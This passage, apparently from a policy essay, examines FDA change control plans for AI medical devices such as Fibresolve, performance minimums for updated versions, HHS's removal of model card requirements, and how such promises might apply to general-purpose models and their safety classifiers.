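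The FDA cleared a change control plan for Fibresolve on 7 November 2025 (FDA, 2025). Under the plan, Imvaria may change the model's architecture, train it on new data, and add inputs such as age, sex and lung function tests. The public summary gives the reason, tests and main risk for each change. The main risk is that the device becomes less accurate or works for fewer kinds of patient. A new version must show "non-inferior absolute performance", meaning it must not be worse by more than a set margin.

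The summary omits that margin, any minimum score, and how doctors will learn of an update, though FDA guidance recommends publishing both the performance requirements and how users will be informed. The FDA's public database does record that Fibresolve has an authorised plan.

The missing numbers appeared almost nine months later in a journal article, *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026). It describes version 2 of Fibresolve, which uses age, sex and a measure of lung capacity as well as the scan. Imvaria's chief executive is a co-author. The researchers tested whether sensitivity was above 30% and specificity above 80%, and whether either had fallen by more than 10 percentage points since version 1.

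| Test on the same patients | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, all 300 patients | 41.0% | 44.6% |
| Specificity, all 300 patients | 86.6% | 88.0% |
| Sensitivity, 137 patients with thin-slice scans | 55.0% | 57.5% |
| Specificity, 137 patients with thin-slice scans | 82.5% | 84.5% |

Version 2 passed, although the improvements are too small to be statistically significant. Its specificity on thin-slice scans, shown in the last row, has a 95% confidence interval (a range of plausible values for the true figure) that goes down to 76%. The study therefore doesn't establish that specificity is above 80% on the scans Fibresolve is meant to read. The FDA had made a similar criticism of version 1.

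The update also leaves two models in use under one name. If a patient's lung capacity value is missing, Fibresolve uses version 1, as it did for 29 of the 300 patients. According to the FDA's summary, the updated device displays the inputs that contributed to each result, so a doctor should be able to tell which model produced it.

### Why a minimum can outlast a launch score

The advantage is easier to see with a stricter minimum. Suppose a company sells software that detects collapsed lungs on X-rays, and its label promises that every released version will detect at least 90% of them. The company tests each version on 1,000 X-rays of collapsed lungs and releases it only if the whole 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity is above 90%.

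| Version | Measured sensitivity | Lower end of the interval | Released? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | 94% | 92.4% | Yes |
| First update | 96% | 94.6% | Yes |
| Second update | 92% | 90.2% | Yes |
| Third update | 91% | 89.1% | No |

A label with only the launch score of 94% would have been too low after the first update and too high after the second. The promise of at least 90% holds for all three released versions, so a hospital can keep relying on it without seeing a new label. The company holds back the third update even though it scored 91%, because its true sensitivity could plausibly be below 90%.

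A hospital that knows only the minimum can't tell whether the software now detects 92% or 96% of collapsed lungs. That is a good reason for the FDA to ask for current performance on the label as well.

The promise could still become false without any update. Suppose the version that scored 92% detects 97% of large collapses but only 72% of small ones, and 80% of the collapses in the company's test were large:

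0.8 × 97% + 0.2 × 72% = 92%

At a clinic where half the collapses are small, the same software would detect only 84.5% of all collapses, below the promised 90%. The promise needs to specify the kind of patients it covers, and a clinic with different patients needs to run its own test of the software.

Fibresolve has this problem. Both versions identified only 11.8% of IPF patients whose lung capacity was still nearly normal, far below the 30% minimum for the whole group. The researchers warn that figures for subgroups are imprecise, but a clinic that mostly sees early disease shouldn't assume that Fibresolve will identify at least 30% of its IPF patients.

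Equipment and medical practice change too. The 300 patients were scanned between 2005 and 2018, and the FDA warned that the results might not apply to modern scanners. Diagnostic guidelines had also changed. The FDA therefore required Imvaria to study the device on modern scans after launch and update the label with the results. Abraham and Bucknall's proposal has no similar requirement to collect new evidence when conditions change.

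Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues reused the old scans to test version 2, so their results don't establish whether it works on new ones. Testing every update on the same patients also becomes less reliable over time, because a maker that tries enough versions will eventually find one that passes by luck.

### How many devices have plans

*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, a study of 168 devices from 2024, found that 28 of them, or 16.7%, had a change control plan. More than half of the 28 were in radiology. The FDA didn't finalise its guidance for AI devices until December 2024, so plans may be more common now.

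Of the 168 public summaries in the study, only 73 reported the patients' sex, and only 26 reported race or ethnicity. A hospital that wants to know whether a device's scores apply to its own patients often can't find even these basic facts.

### A model card for hospital software, and its removal

Hospitals also use predictive tools, such as scores for a patient's risk of readmission, that come with their electronic health record software. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) certifies this software, and the National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* explains that healthcare providers need certified products to earn higher Medicare payments. Developers therefore have a strong commercial reason to follow the certification rules.

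In late 2023, HHS finalised a rule called HTI-1, which required developers to disclose "source attributes" for predictive tools in certified software. HHS called this a model card requirement. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) counts 31 attributes and describes the rule as the first federal transparency requirement for these tools. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program and Information Blocking* (2026) lists some, including the intended use, target patients, known risks, training data and process for external validation. A doctor could use the attributes to check whether a tool was designed for patients like theirs.

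The attributes covered how the developer built and maintained a tool. HTI-1 also required annual reviews, according to The Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026). A yearly review can catch problems that a rule triggered by updates would miss, such as an unchanged tool becoming less accurate because the hospital's patients have changed.

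The requirement took effect at the beginning of 2025, Healthcare Dive reported. That December, ASTP/ONC, the HHS office in charge of certification, proposed removing it. Its *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* says the proposed cuts to the certification rules would reduce burden and costs for developers and healthcare providers. The office also cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*.

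The wider proposal drew more than 6,400 comments, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*. The American Hospital Association, whose members use these tools, asked the office to keep the requirement unchanged. The California Attorney General (2026) compared the source attributes to a nutrition label.

The office was right to ask whether anyone benefited from the disclosures, since a label that doctors never open still costs money to produce. But developers had been publishing source attributes for less than a year, which is very little time to show an effect on patients. The lack of evidence was a better reason to study how doctors used the information than to remove it.

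The office removed the requirement anyway. The Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) reports that the office published the final rule on 28 October 2026, with most of it taking effect on 28 December. The office had proposed to remove 34 of its 60 certification criteria and removed only 14. But it eliminated all the source attribute requirements, along with the rules on managing the risks of predictive tools.

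Developers may still have duties under FDA rules, anti-discrimination law and their contracts with customers, according to The National Law Review. A hospital could require source attributes in its next contract, though a small hospital may lack the bargaining power. Developers may leave existing attributes in their software, and doctors could keep reading them after the certification rules stop requiring anyone to keep them accurate.

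### What general-purpose models lack

Change control plans suit a device like Fibresolve because it does one job and gives one of two answers, and doctors can establish fairly well whether an answer was right. In Imvaria's test, 94.7% of patients had surgical tissue that helped confirm the diagnosis. The FDA also reviews the plan in advance and can act if the company breaks it.

A general-purpose model is used for too many tasks for a developer to set a minimum level of performance for each, and an update can improve performance on one task while making it worse on another. The October 2025 version of GPT-5 handled conversations about mental health much better than its predecessor but did slightly worse on factual questions.

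The right answer also often depends on policy, and the developer decides how to score responses. OpenAI gave the launch version of GPT-5.5 Instant 0.827 for avoiding hateful content in May and 1.000 in August, probably because it had changed the test or the grader. If OpenAI had promised a minimum of 0.9, the same model's score would have fallen below it in May and met it in August. A promised minimum therefore needs a fixed test and scoring method.

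No US regulator authorises a list of future changes to general-purpose models before release, as the FDA does for medical AI. The EU's Code of Practice requires something similar to a change plan, in that providers of the most capable models must list the conditions under which their safety argument would fail.

General-purpose models also face deliberate attacks. Patients don't try to fool Fibresolve, but people keep inventing new jailbreaks, so a model could still meet a minimum measured on old attacks while becoming easier to misuse.

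A developer could still promise a minimum performance for one narrow part of its system. For a classifier that screens requests about biological weapons, it could promise never to release a version that blocks less than 95% of a fixed set of harmful requests. An outside body would need to keep the set secret, run the test, and add new attacks as people discover them. After each addition, the developer would need to retest the classifier and might have to withdraw the promise.
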